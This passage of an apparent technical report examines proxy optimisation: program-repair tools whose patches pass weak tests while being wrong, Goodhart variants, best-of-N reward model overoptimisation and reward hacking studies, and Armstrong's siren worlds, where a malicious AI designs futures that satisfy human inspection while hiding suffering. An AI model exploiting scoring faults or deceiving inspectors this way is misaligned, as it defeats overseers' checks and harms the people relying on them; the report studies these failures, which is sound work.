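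Better tests didn't lead GenProg to correct patches either. Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran the tool again. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. Qi and colleagues suggest that the search may have been too inefficient, or that its space held no correct patches for these defects. Some evidence supports the second explanation. The search space of a newer tool, SPR, contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and only three of those patches were also in GenProg's space.

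### Repair tools in large spaces

Qi and colleagues concluded that future tools would need richer search spaces and better ways to search them. Two of them, Long and Rinard, tested the effect of richer spaces in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016). They used 69 of the same defects, from eight large open-source programs. They left out the other 36 because those were deliberate changes to what a program does, not faults.

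The study covers two program-repair tools, SPR and its successor, Prophet. Both first rank the program's statements by how likely each is to contain the fault, giving priority to those that run in the failing tests and seldom in the passing ones. They then apply a fixed set of edits to the highest-ranked statements, such as adding a condition to an if-statement or replacing one variable with another. The tools search the same space in different orders, SPR by following hand-written rules and Prophet by using a statistical model trained on patches by human programmers.

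Long and Rinard varied the space in three ways. The tools could edit the top 100, 200, 300 or 2,000 statements. They could use only simple conditions, such as a variable being equal to a number, or also richer ones that compare two variables or use "less than". They could replace a value only with another single value, or also with a short expression. This gives 16 configurations, and 1,104 search spaces for the 69 defects. No space contained a correct patch for 45 of the defects, or more than four correct patches for any of the other 24. Long and Rinard ran both tools on these 24 defects in every configuration, for up to 12 hours per run, and recorded every patch that passed.

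The paper reports results for the php interpreter separately. The interpreter has 8,471 tests, while none of the other seven programs has more than 773 and four have fewer than 80. The table compares Prophet's standard configuration (200 statements and no richer edits) with its largest one.

| Prophet's results | Other programs, standard space | Other programs, largest space | php, standard space | php, largest space |
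|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of patch templates | 46,378 | 574,325 | 26,512 | 356,105 |
| Defects with a correct patch in the space | 6 | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| Correct patch was the first to pass | 5 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| A wrong patch passed first and blocked the correct one | 1 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Correct patch in the space, but nothing passed in 12 hours | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

A patch template is an edit with a blank for the tool to fill in, such as an added condition, so one template can yield many patches.

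Outside php, the largest space contained correct patches for five more defects than the standard space, but Prophet returned correct patches for three fewer. Most of the loss came from patches that passed the tests but were wrong. Prophet found a passing patch for nine defects in each space, and the first one it found was correct for five defects in the standard space and two in the largest. These figures cover only defects with a correct patch in at least one of the spaces, so the share of correct patches over all 69 defects would be lower.

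Allowing richer conditions can make results worse even when no templates are added. In the standard space, Prophet found 2,564 passing patches outside php within the time limit, and seven of them were correct. With richer conditions, which gave it more ways to fill each blank in a template, it found 10,968 passing patches, and six were correct. The number of defects where the correct patch came first fell from five to four.

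The php result has a different explanation. The standard space already contained a correct patch for all 13 defects, so enlarging it could only make things worse. Prophet lost six defects, five to timeouts and one to a false pass. But strong tests didn't rule out false passes. When Long and Rinard kept the 200 statements and added only the richer conditions, the number of defects where the correct patch came first fell from ten to seven. No run timed out, and wrong patches that passed first caused the whole drop.

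Weak tests also use up time. A tool can discard a patch at its first failed test, but it has to run every test on a patch that passes, so a large number of false passes slows the search for other patches.

The results for SPR are less dramatic. Outside php, the correct patch came first for one or two defects in every configuration, while the number of defects with a correct patch in the space rose from 4 to 11. Larger spaces gave SPR almost no benefit, but its number of correct first patches was already too low to fall much.

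These results come from 24 defects, and the fall from five to two is a difference of only three. Long and Rinard had also built both tools around the standard configuration and had already used it on these defects, which may have given it an advantage. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other tools and defects, but point to similar findings in other studies. One of these, *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015), covered 224 defects in Java programs and checked 42 passing patches by hand, of which only eight were clearly correct. It notes that its tools stopped at the first patch that passed, so a correct one may have been among the patches they had not tried.

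Newer tools use language models to write patches. In *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (November 2026), an audit of 33 studies, Wu, Feng and colleagues warn that Long and Rinard's ratios of wrong to correct patches are specific to the systems those two measured. A larger pool of candidates from a language model gives a search more chances to find both valid patches and wrong ones that pass the tests, and the balance between them can be quite different. In one study that they review, researchers examined 877 patches that three systems had produced and that had passed a benchmark's tests. Running all of the developers' tests showed that 68 were wrong. Automatically generated tests showed that another 215 behaved differently from the developers' own patches, which doesn't always mean that they were wrong. The other 594, about two thirds, had no known fault.

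These systems can edit any file in any way, so far more candidates exist than in Prophet's largest space. The comparison with Long and Rinard isn't exact, because their ratios of hundreds to one count every passing patch that a tool found, while the 877 are only the patches that the systems submitted. Still, the high share of patches without a known fault suggests that language models propose sensible edits much more often than the older tools did.

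### When a larger space is worth having

Enlarging the search space helps if the smaller space lacked the answer. When Long and Rinard doubled the number of statements from 100 to 200, Prophet's correct first patches rose from 12 to 15 over all the programs, because the space now held correct patches for three more defects and Prophet's ranking could still find them. Going beyond 200 statements could add few correct patches and many more wrong ones. For one defect in the web server lighttpd, the space had to extend to the 1,926th-ranked statement to include the correct patch.

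A larger space can also be easier to search. Kanade compares two ways of describing a Boolean function, here a rule for when a set of switches turns on a light. In the first, the light is on in any of three cases, each a list of switches that must be up or down. In the second, the light is on if a list of conditions all hold, each requiring at least one of up to three switch positions. Any function of the first kind can also be written in the second form, so the second space is larger. Finding a function of the first kind that fits the tests is NP-complete, and nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The second space has a fast method, but it needs more tests. With thirty switches and e = d = 0.05, Kanade's counts of the two spaces give about 2,600 tests for the first and 3 million for the second.

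### Search order as a prior

A search can often handle a very large space if it tries the likely candidates first. To measure the effect of the order, Long and Rinard imagined a developer who reads the first ten passing patches for each defect and stops at a correct one. In the standard space outside php, the developer finds correct patches for five defects after reading 45 patches in Prophet's order, compared with an expected 2.1 defects after reading 76 patches in random order. The order matters less on php, where the developer finds correct patches for 11 defects in Prophet's order and an expected 10.4 in random order, because the tests have already removed most of the wrong patches.

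Prophet's ranking became less useful as the space grew. Outside php, with 100 statements and no richer edits, the first template that could yield a correct patch ranked 589th on average out of about 20,000. In the largest space, it ranked about 148,000th out of 574,000. A larger space tends to add correct patches in unlikely places, which is why they weren't in the smaller space.

The Occam bound can take the order into account. Before drawing any tests, the searcher gives each candidate a weight w, so that the weights add up to at most 1. This is a prior, a statement of which candidates she considers likely before seeing any evidence. The same proof then works if each bad candidate has at most a chance of w × d of passing, and the number of tests that a candidate needs becomes

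(1/e) × (ln(1/w) + ln(1/d)).

If all weights are equal, w is 1/|H| and the formula reduces to the original bound. With unequal weights, the size of the space no longer appears in the formula. A candidate with a weight of one in a thousand needs 199 tests for e = d = 0.05, even if the space is infinite. If the intended answer has a very low weight, it needs more tests.

A common choice is to give shorter programs more weight. Levin search, which the mathematician Leonid Levin described in 1973, runs all possible programs side by side and gives each L-bit program about 2⁻ᴸ of the computing time. If an L-bit program produces a passing answer in t steps, the search finds an answer within roughly 2ᴸ × t steps. For a 20-bit program that takes 1,000 steps, this is about a billion steps, even though there are infinitely many programs. The search still returns the first answer that passes, so if a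 wrong program passes the test and is shorter and faster than the intended one, Levin search will normally reach it first.

Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, argues that the Occam bound doesn't justify trying simple candidates first. The proof works because there are few short programs, and it would work equally well for any other small set that the searcher fixes in advance. In his example, the searcher numbers all programs and considers only those whose number is m raised to the power mᵐ, where m is a prime no larger than the number of tests. Nearly all of these programs are extremely long, but there are few of them, so one that passes every test is probably accurate. He adds that Occam's razor is supposed to lead to true theories, while the bound concerns accurate predictions, and a model known to be false can sometimes predict better than the true one.

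Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, sees more merit in the argument for simplicity. A simpler set of hypotheses has better guarantees, which is a reason to prefer it. But the guarantees are relative to the chosen set, so the searcher's prior knowledge about the problem limits how far she should simplify the set. Trying simpler answers first helps if the intended answer is likely to be simple in the language the search uses.

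In the stairwell light example, the outcome depends on the language. Suppose the electrician describes each function by listing the cases in which the light is on, and counts the switch positions he mentions. The shortest of the eight functions that pass the five-row test needs five mentions: the first switch is up, or the second is up and the third down, or the second is down and the third up. Parity needs twelve, more than any of the other seven, so a search in order of length would reach it last. If the language also has a symbol for "exactly one of these two is on", parity needs only three mentions and ties for first place with three wrong functions.

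## What goes wrong when the search goes on for the highest score?

A candidate can get a high proxy score because it is good or because the score overrates it, and a search that draws many candidates and returns the one with the highest score selects for both. The reason to search this way is that the score distinguishes candidates that barely passed from those that passed easily, while a search that stops at the first pass treats them the same.

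This is the simplest form of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers rely on them for control. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of decision-making agents, lists all four and illustrates the first with a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. The table extends the example to the other three.

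| Variant | What separates the score from the goal | What happens to the team |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score tracks the goal imperfectly, so the highest scores partly reflect other things | The tallest applicant plays well, but seldom best |
| Extremal | The search reaches scores so extreme that the usual relationship no longer holds | Applicants far taller than any professional often have a medical condition that makes running hard |
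| Causal | Score and goal go together, but raising the score doesn't raise the goal | Thick insoles make the players taller and no better |
| Adversarial | Somebody with other aims manipulates the score | Applicants lie about their height |

The causal variant is the least obvious. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains that in this variant the relationship between proxy and goal isn't causal, so changing one may not change the other. A coach who measures applicants himself and chooses among them as they are mainly has to worry about the regressional and extremal variants. Those two are also the main risks for a search that draws from a fixed generator and scores each candidate with a fixed proxy.

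### Half the winner's score is luck

Suppose each candidate's score is the sum of its true value and an error, both drawn independently from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The searcher sees only the score. Because the true value and the error have the same distribution, each contributes half of the score on average, so a candidate that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. The expected true value of the highest-scoring candidate is likewise half its score.

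| Candidates drawn (N) | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Highest true value in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

On average, a searcher who takes the winning score at face value overestimates the candidate by 1.8 with 100 draws and by 2.7 with 10,000. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. It happens even when the errors average zero over all candidates, because overestimated candidates are more likely to win. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the highest bid tends to come from a bidder who has overestimated what the item is worth.

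As the number of draws N grows, the top-scoring answer's score overstates its true value by more, but that true value also rises. A searcher who wants the best answer, and who doesn't use the score to estimate how good it is, should keep drawing as long as each draw takes little effort.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for normal distributions with any variances. If both averages are zero,

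expected true value = score × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error)).

If the variance of the error is four times the variance of the true value, only a fifth of the winner's score reflects its true value. A higher score still means a better candidate on average, so this kind of noise can't make the true value fall as the search goes on.

*Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest variant to beat, because the searcher can use Bayes' theorem to adjust each score downward. If every candidate's error has the same variance, the adjustment makes the estimates more accurate but doesn't change which candidate ranks first. It can change the ranking if some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A candidate that scores 3 with an error variance of 4 then has an expected true value of 0.6, while one that scores 2 with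 an error variance of 0.25 has an expected true value of 1.6.

### When a higher score means a worse candidate

The normal distribution makes large errors extremely rare. In the example above, the most likely way to reach a score of 10 is a true value of 5 and an error of 5. A true value of 0 with an error of 10 is about 70 billion times less likely. If large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, a very high score usually comes from a very large error.

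El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use the same basic model, in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. When the error is normally distributed, they find only a weak Goodhart effect. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores, so choosing a higher score there tends to give a worse result on the goal.

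Suppose the true values are still standard normal and the errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. This is also a bell curve, but the chance of an error larger than z shrinks only as 1/z³. The expected true value peaks at about 1, for candidates that score between 3 and 4, then drops to 0.2 at a score of 20 and 0.04 at a score of 100. With 10,000 draws, the top score is typically above 20, so the search returns a candidate hardly better than a random one. With normal errors, the same search returned a candidate with a true value of 2.7.

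This can happen without a power law. Suppose the errors are normally distributed again, but one candidate in 1,000 triggers a fault in the scoring program that adds 10 points, whatever the candidate's true value.

| Candidates drawn (N) | Winner's true value, no fault | Winner's true value, with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 3,000 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
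| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

A batch of 100 draws seldom contains a faulty score. A batch of 3,000 contains about three, and one of them is almost always the highest. In still larger batches, the search can choose the best among many faulty scores, so the true value rises again, but 100,000 draws do only as well as 100 would with a sound program.

### A limit on how far the output may move

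One safeguard against extreme selection is to limit how far the output may move from what the generator would normally produce. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, expressed in nats. To calculate it, we divide each answer's probability after selection by its probability before, take the natural logarithm, and average the results over the answers that the selection returns.

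For best-of-N, the divergence depends only on N. Let u be the share of all possible draws that score below the winner. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For the best of N, the density at u is N × uᴺ⁻¹, because the other N − 1 draws must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of this density gives

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N,

which is 3.6 nats for 100 draws and 8.2 for 10,000. Multiplying the number of draws by 100 adds only about 4.6 nats.

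Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that keeping the KL divergence small gives no protection if the errors in the reward have heavy tails. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) summarises their argument as saying that errors dominate among the highest rewards, especially with heavy tails, and that a KL penalty can't remove them.

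A small change to a generator can greatly raise its average proxy score without improving its answers. Suppose the chance that an answer's proxy score exceeds c is 1/c², for any c above 1. The average score is then 2. Now suppose the generator changes so that one answer in 1,000 is drawn from those that score over a million, which normally make up one in a trillion. The average score rises from 2 to about 2,000, but the KL divergence from the original generator is only about 0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻¹²), or 0.02 nats, a tenth of the divergence from best-of-2 sampling. If those high scores are entirely error, the answers that get them are no better than average, and the true value hasn't improved.

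This fails when scores are normally distributed. Swapping in one answer per 1,000 that scores above c raises the average by about 0.001 × c and adds about 0.0005 × c² nats of divergence, so raising the average by 1,000 would take about 500 million nats. In this case, a limit on divergence also limits how much the search can exploit errors. The search method also matters. Best-of-N would need around a trillion draws to find one of the million-point answers, while training that gradually shifts the generator towards higher scores might find one sooner.

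### A score that leaves something out

A proxy can also fail without any random error, by ignoring something that matters. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's 2020 model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, which all compete for limited resources, but the agent's objective covers only some of them. According to Gao and colleagues, the result is that leaving out relevant attributes leads, under certain conditions, to an unbounded loss of value, whatever the method of optimisation.

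Suppose a builder has a budget of 10 to divide between floor space (a) and insulation (b). The owner values the house at log a + log b, but the builder is scored only on a. The plans start with 1 spent on each.

| Spent on floor space | Spent on insulation | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | about 0 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.3 |

While part of the budget is unspent, the owner can add floor space without giving up anything else. After that, adding floor space means spending less on insulation. The score keeps rising, but never above log 10 (about 2.3), while the value falls without limit.

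This happens only if the two attributes compete for the same resource, the loss from neglecting insulation is unlimited, and the builder can cut insulation almost to nothing. If the building code required at least 0.5 for insulation, the final value would be at least 1.6. The owner would be worse off than at the peak but better off than at the start.

### The curve in reward models

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how the true value changes with selection in the kind of reward models that developers use to train chatbots. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Because these choices are expensive to collect, the researchers replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true value. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters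 on 90,000 of them. They then ran best-of-N with each proxy on answers from GPT-3 models and recorded the winning answer's gold score.

The gold score rose with N and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that the gain over a single draw fits

gain = d × (α − β × d), where d = √KL.

They chose the formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. The constants α and β depend on the proxy model and its training data. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. For example, if the peak came at N = 148, or 4 nats, the gain would return to zero at 16 nats, or about 24 million draws. So N has to exceed its best value by a very large factor before the search does worse than taking the first draw.

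Normal errors alone can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the linear term, α, partly to regressional Goodhart, and most of β to extremal Goodhart. Hard selection favours answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, and the proxy's score is less reliable on such answers. For instance, if longer answers were always better there, the proxy may learn to reward length without limit.

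Larger proxy models had smaller values of β, and more training data also helped. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gave better answers from the start and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller model's.

The researchers also trained models by reinforcement learning to raise the proxy score. The gold score again rose and then fell, but it followed a different formula, d × (α − β × log d), and a given change in score took much more divergence. Divergence therefore isn't a good way to compare how hard two different methods optimise. Penalising divergence didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence, and had about the same effect as stopping the training earlier.

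All these models are small and old by current standards. The experiment also leaves out one source of error in real training, because a gold model can't reveal cases where people's choices misrepresent what they want. But the curve doesn't depend on having a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons. With GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results too. Correcting for length didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse.

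### How much the comparisons can support

The 2022 study found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, true rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, M is the number of comparisons, K is the divergence allowed, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. They prove that

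gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The searcher has no information about the rest, so it can expect to do no better than the highest of about 2pM normal draws, which grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of that number. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), allowing more divergence can't raise this limit. For best-of-N, the number of draws worth making therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

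To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000, then scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score at any N. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

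These results are much stronger evidence against fast growth than for the exact formula. A curve in log M explained 99.0% of the variation, and it fit slightly better than √(log M) when the smallest proxy learned from noisy labels. For the larger proxies, √(log M) was more clearly the better fit. If the peak is proportional to √(log M), collecting 500 times as many comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises it by only 40%.

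### Rise, fall, or both

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) distinguish four ways the true reward can change as selection gets stronger. It can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline from the start. In their analysis, the pattern depends on how the true reward changes with the proxy score at the two ends of the range of proxy scores. The true reward rises and then falls when it increases with the proxy score among the lowest-scoring answers and decreases among the highest-scoring ones.

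Their toy example has a proxy score x that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a true reward proportional to x¹² × (1 − x). The reward peaks at x = 12/13, or 0.92, and falls to zero at x = 1. If the peak reward is set to 1, the average reward is 0.19 for a single draw, 0.68 for the draw with the highest proxy score out of 12 or 13, 0.27 for the highest out of 100, and 0.03 for the highest out of 1,000. The true reward rises with the proxy score over more than 90% of possible answers, but picking the highest score from 1,000 draws still gives a lower average reward than a single draw.

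Khalaf and colleagues also produced the effect with real text. They generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and used a proxy score that agreed with the true score except in the top few percent, where they reversed the order. With only the top 5% reversed, a softer rule, which chooses at random but favours higher scores, beat best-of-N by 10% from about N = 50 onward. The researchers had tuned the softer rule's strength against the true reward. This result makes sense because a batch of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one summary from the top 5%.

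In a more realistic test, they trained small proxy models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons from a gold model. In some versions, a quarter of the labels were wrong. They scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts and again found that, with some proxies, the gold score rose and then fell. When a higher proxy score means a lower gold score throughout, it is best to ignore the proxy's scores and return a random answer.

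The paper's main theorem, that a bounded true reward can change direction at most once under best-of-N and several other methods, is too broad. The faulty scoring program above is a counterexample, because the winner's true value rises, falls and rises again. Capping the true values at plus or minus 10 would make them bounded without visibly changing the result. The theorem does hold for best-of-N if the average true reward itself changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. In practice, a searcher can't be sure that a falling true reward won't recover, or that a steady rise will last.

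### Right and wrong answers at the top

For problems with definite answers, best-of-N succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. Yano and colleagues, in a paper from October 2026, use this to predict how a search will go. If right and wrong answers both have normally distributed scores, going from one draw to two helps if right answers score higher on average, but as N grows, the top scores eventually come from whichever kind has the larger standard deviation, no matter how much lower its average is.

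Suppose half of all answers are right. The right answers have an average score of 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the wrong ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Candidates drawn (N) | Chance that the winner is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 30 | 87% |
| 100 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 78% |
| 10,000 | 64% |
| 1,000,000 | 20% |

Even ten draws include a right answer 99.9% of the time, so the decline is not due to a lack of right answers. An answer that scores 3.6 has an 88% chance of being right, the highest for any score. The chance falls to 60% at a score of 6 and 23% at 7. A longer search finds higher-scoring answers, and beyond 3.6 these are less likely to be right, which is one reason to consider stopping at a set score.

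Yano and colleagues estimate the point where the wrong answers catch up as

n* = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

In the example, n* is e⁸, or about 3,000. It is very sensitive to the inputs. If right answers averaged 1 instead of 2, it would be about 7. According to the paper, n* isn't exactly the best number of draws and can be far off. Here, success peaks at around 30 draws and has dropped to about 70% by 3,000.

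To see which case is common, they used six recent reward models to score the answers that Brown and colleagues had published for their study of repeated sampling. There were 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. The table lists the condition for normal scores that corresponds to each of the four courses, and the share of cases that met it.

| Course | Higher average score | Larger spread | Share of cases |
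|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | Right answers | Right answers | 18% |
| Rise, then fall | Right answers | Wrong answers | 71% |
| Fall, then rise | Wrong answers | Right answers | 1.4% |
| Immediate decline | Wrong answers | Wrong answers | 10% |

Most cases therefore meet the condition for an eventual fall, but the fall may come only after far more draws than anyone would make. The scores also aren't exactly normal. On one set of mathematics problems, a normal curve usually passed a test of fit for fewer than half of the problems, and skewed curves did better. The theory covers many other distributions, and for all of them the outcome depends on how the two tails compare. Even heavy-tailed scores do no harm if the right answers dominate the tail.

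An average over all problems can hide a fall in accuracy on some of them. With one of the reward models, Skywork's 1.7-billion-parameter version, overall accuracy rose from 33% at 32 draws to 37% at 8,192, but it fell from 16% to 4% on the problems where Yano and colleagues identified a decline. They selected these problems because accuracy fell on them, so the drop is expected.

They also tried stopping each search at an estimate of n*. The rule needs no right answers to learn from. It fits two bell curves to the scores so far and assumes the curve with the higher average represents the right answers. After at least 32 draws, it stops if the other curve is wider and the estimated n* has passed. With a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI and a limit of 8,192 draws, the rule used 32% less computation and raised accuracy from 5.7% to 11.6% on the problems with a decline. Overall accuracy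 rose from 34.3% to 35.0%. With Skywork's 1.7-billion-parameter model, the rule used 28% less computation and left overall accuracy unchanged at 37.3%.

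## When does stopping at good enough do better than maximising?

Stopping at good enough does better when intended answers make up a larger share of the passing candidates than of the top-scoring ones. Suppose 100 intended answers and 20 wrong ones all score 0.9 on some proxy. Another wrong answer, an exploit, scores 1.0 because it triggers a bug in the scoring program. Every other candidate scores below 0.9. A searcher who picks at random among the candidates that score at least 0.9 has a 100 in 121 chance, or about 83%, of getting an intended answer. A searcher who takes the highest-scoring candidate always gets the exploit.

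Changing the population can make the random pick nearly useless or make maximising perfect.

| Candidates scoring 0.9 | Candidates scoring 1.0 | Random pick from 0.9 up is right | Highest score is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 intended, 20 decoys | 1 exploit | 83% | 0% |
| 100 intended, 5,000 decoys | 1 exploit | 2% | 0% |
| 95 intended, 5,000 decoys | 5 intended | 2% | 100% |

Decoys make a random pick much less likely to find the intended answer, but they don't affect maximising, which considers only the top score. With 5,000 decoys and an exploit, picking at random still does better, but it finds the intended answer only 2% of the time, while maximising never does.

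Few searchers can rate every candidate. Suppose the first row's whole space holds 121,000 candidates, each equally likely to be drawn, so one draw in 1,000 scores at least 0.9.

| Rule | Draws | Chance of an intended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first score of at least 0.9 | 1,000 on average | 83% |
| Best of 1,000 | 1,000 | 52% |
| Best of 5,000 | 5,000 | 79% |
| Best of 100,000 | 100,000 | 36% |
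| Best of 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.02% |

A batch of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing nothing that scores 0.9, and a batch of 100,000 has a 56% chance of containing the exploit. The best batch size is about 5,000, which still does slightly worse than the first-pass rule and takes five times as many draws.

### Siren worlds

In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, Stuart Armstrong (2014) argued for stopping at good enough with a thought experiment. People ask a powerful and malicious AI to design possible futures. The AI has to answer honestly and bring about whichever future they approve, so it can do harm only through its choice of what to show them. They judge each future by their *inspection criteria*, which include their values and every method they have for examining a world. A world is far more complicated than these criteria, so the AI can design one that satisfies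 them all and fill the parts nobody inspects with suffering. Armstrong calls this a *siren world*.

Armstrong uses the malicious AI only to show that such worlds are possible. If they are, a search through all possible worlds will find them even if nobody designed them. He worries even more about *marketing worlds*, which score highest because everything in them serves to impress the inspector. A marketing world hides no malice, but optimising it to impress may leave little room for making it good. He imagines two superintelligences, one with a population of happy people it leaves alone and one with puppets it can make do or appear to feel anything. If both know the inspector's scale, the one with the puppets can get the higher score. Adding an automated check or a second inspection doesn't solve this, because the search then selects for worlds that pass those too.

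As a remedy, Armstrong proposes defining an acceptable world as one that people would judge pretty cool, or even really great, and picking at random among the acceptable ones. He expects siren and marketing worlds to outrank good worlds but to be much rarer, as in the first row of the decoy table.

Armstrong also considered taking the best of a limited number of random worlds. A thousand would be very unlikely to include a siren or marketing world, but he guessed that it would take at least a trillion to find a good one, and the risk of including a siren or marketing world grows with the number. A reader suggested taking the first acceptable world instead, which removes the need to guess a batch size, and Armstrong added a note to the post saying that this was better.

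His last proposal restricts the search to worlds that people could reach through 25 yes-or-no decisions, such as which charities to support. That gives 2²⁵ worlds, about 34 million, which he thought too few to include a marketing world by chance. The decisions matter for the future, so he expected some of the worlds to be acceptable. The proposal fails if one of the decisions creates an AI that optimises for passing the inspection. A reader pointed out that even buying shares in a start-up could do this, if the company built such an AI years later.

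### Are the top scorers worse than the rest?

Several readers disputed that maximising would turn out badly. One of them agreed that the best-looking world is probably not the best world, but denied that this makes it worse than a random acceptable one. If appearance and quality are unrelated among acceptable worlds, maximising and picking an acceptable world at random do equally well on average. If they are still positively related, maximising does better, and people presumably chose their criteria because of that relationship.

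Armstrong replied that resources are limited, so the world with the most bananas is likely to contain no apples. Another reader thought good things usually come together, just as an engineer who optimises a car for speed and efficiency will end up with an aerodynamic one, even if nobody asks for that. Armstrong answered that there may well be worlds with plenty of two good things, but the world with the most of one needn't have much of the other.

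A third reader explained how the relationship might reverse. Across all worlds, those that seem better tend to be better. But as worlds get better, real improvements become harder to find, while exploiting an inspector's biases stays about as hard as before. A search for worlds that seem even better will therefore rely increasingly on exploiting those biases.

The objection is logically correct. Armstrong's argument requires trade-offs or exploits to dominate among the highest scores, because it isn't enough for the proxy and the goal to have different peaks. The builder who gave up insulation for floor space meets this condition, but the car designer doesn't. For random scoring errors, whether the condition holds depends on the tails of the score distributions. Armstrong's claim is plausible for a search through every possible world, which would reach whatever exploits exist, but much less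 plausible for someone choosing the best of ten drafts.

Accepting good enough doesn't correct a wrong score, but it can still find the right answer more often than maximising does. In the first row of the decoy table, where the score is wrong, it is right 83% of the time and maximising is never right. One critic was horrified by the idea of satisficing with an incomplete specification and described it as "doing the wrong thing less effectively", but in this case the less effective search gives better results.

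A better response, if the searcher can manage it, is to work out how far to trust each score. If she knew the chance that each candidate is right, she could maximise that chance, and no form of satisficing would do better. Stopping at good enough is useful when she suspects that some of the top scores are wrong but can't tell which. When a later reader asked Armstrong whether careful modelling of uncertainty and preferences would deal with the problem, he largely agreed, but thought some pressure against optimising might still be useful.

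### Worlds that are almost right

A reader also objected that bad worlds may be too common for a random pick to avoid, giving the example of worlds run by an AI whose designers got its values almost right. These could look like siren or marketing worlds, and they might far outnumber the good ones because it is easier to get an AI's values slightly wrong than exactly right.

This is the second row of the decoy table, and it weakens Armstrong's case more than the doubts about the top scorers do. His remedy relies on most acceptable worlds being good, and his only evidence for that is the rarity of siren and marketing worlds. In software, near misses often outnumber correct programs. Outside php, for example, nearly all the passing patches that Prophet found were wrong. Prophet relied on its search order to reach correct patches early, an advantage that a random pick lacks.

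Readers discussed where that help might come from. One noted that relaxing the demand for X doesn't by itself provide more of anything else, because something has to be optimising for the other things too. Another suggested that Armstrong's argument would work if the random pick favoured plausible worlds. People with human values help bring those worlds about, so the worlds would tend to include things people want but forgot to specify. In this report's terms, a good generator makes up for a weak test. Armstrong's 25 decisions may work this way, but a uniform draw from all possible worlds doesn't.

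Accepting a good-enough answer also gives no protection if an adversary chooses the candidates. Armstrong agreed that people who asked a malicious AI for an acceptable world would be in as much trouble as people who asked for the best one, and probably more.

### Does one bad world matter, or only their share?

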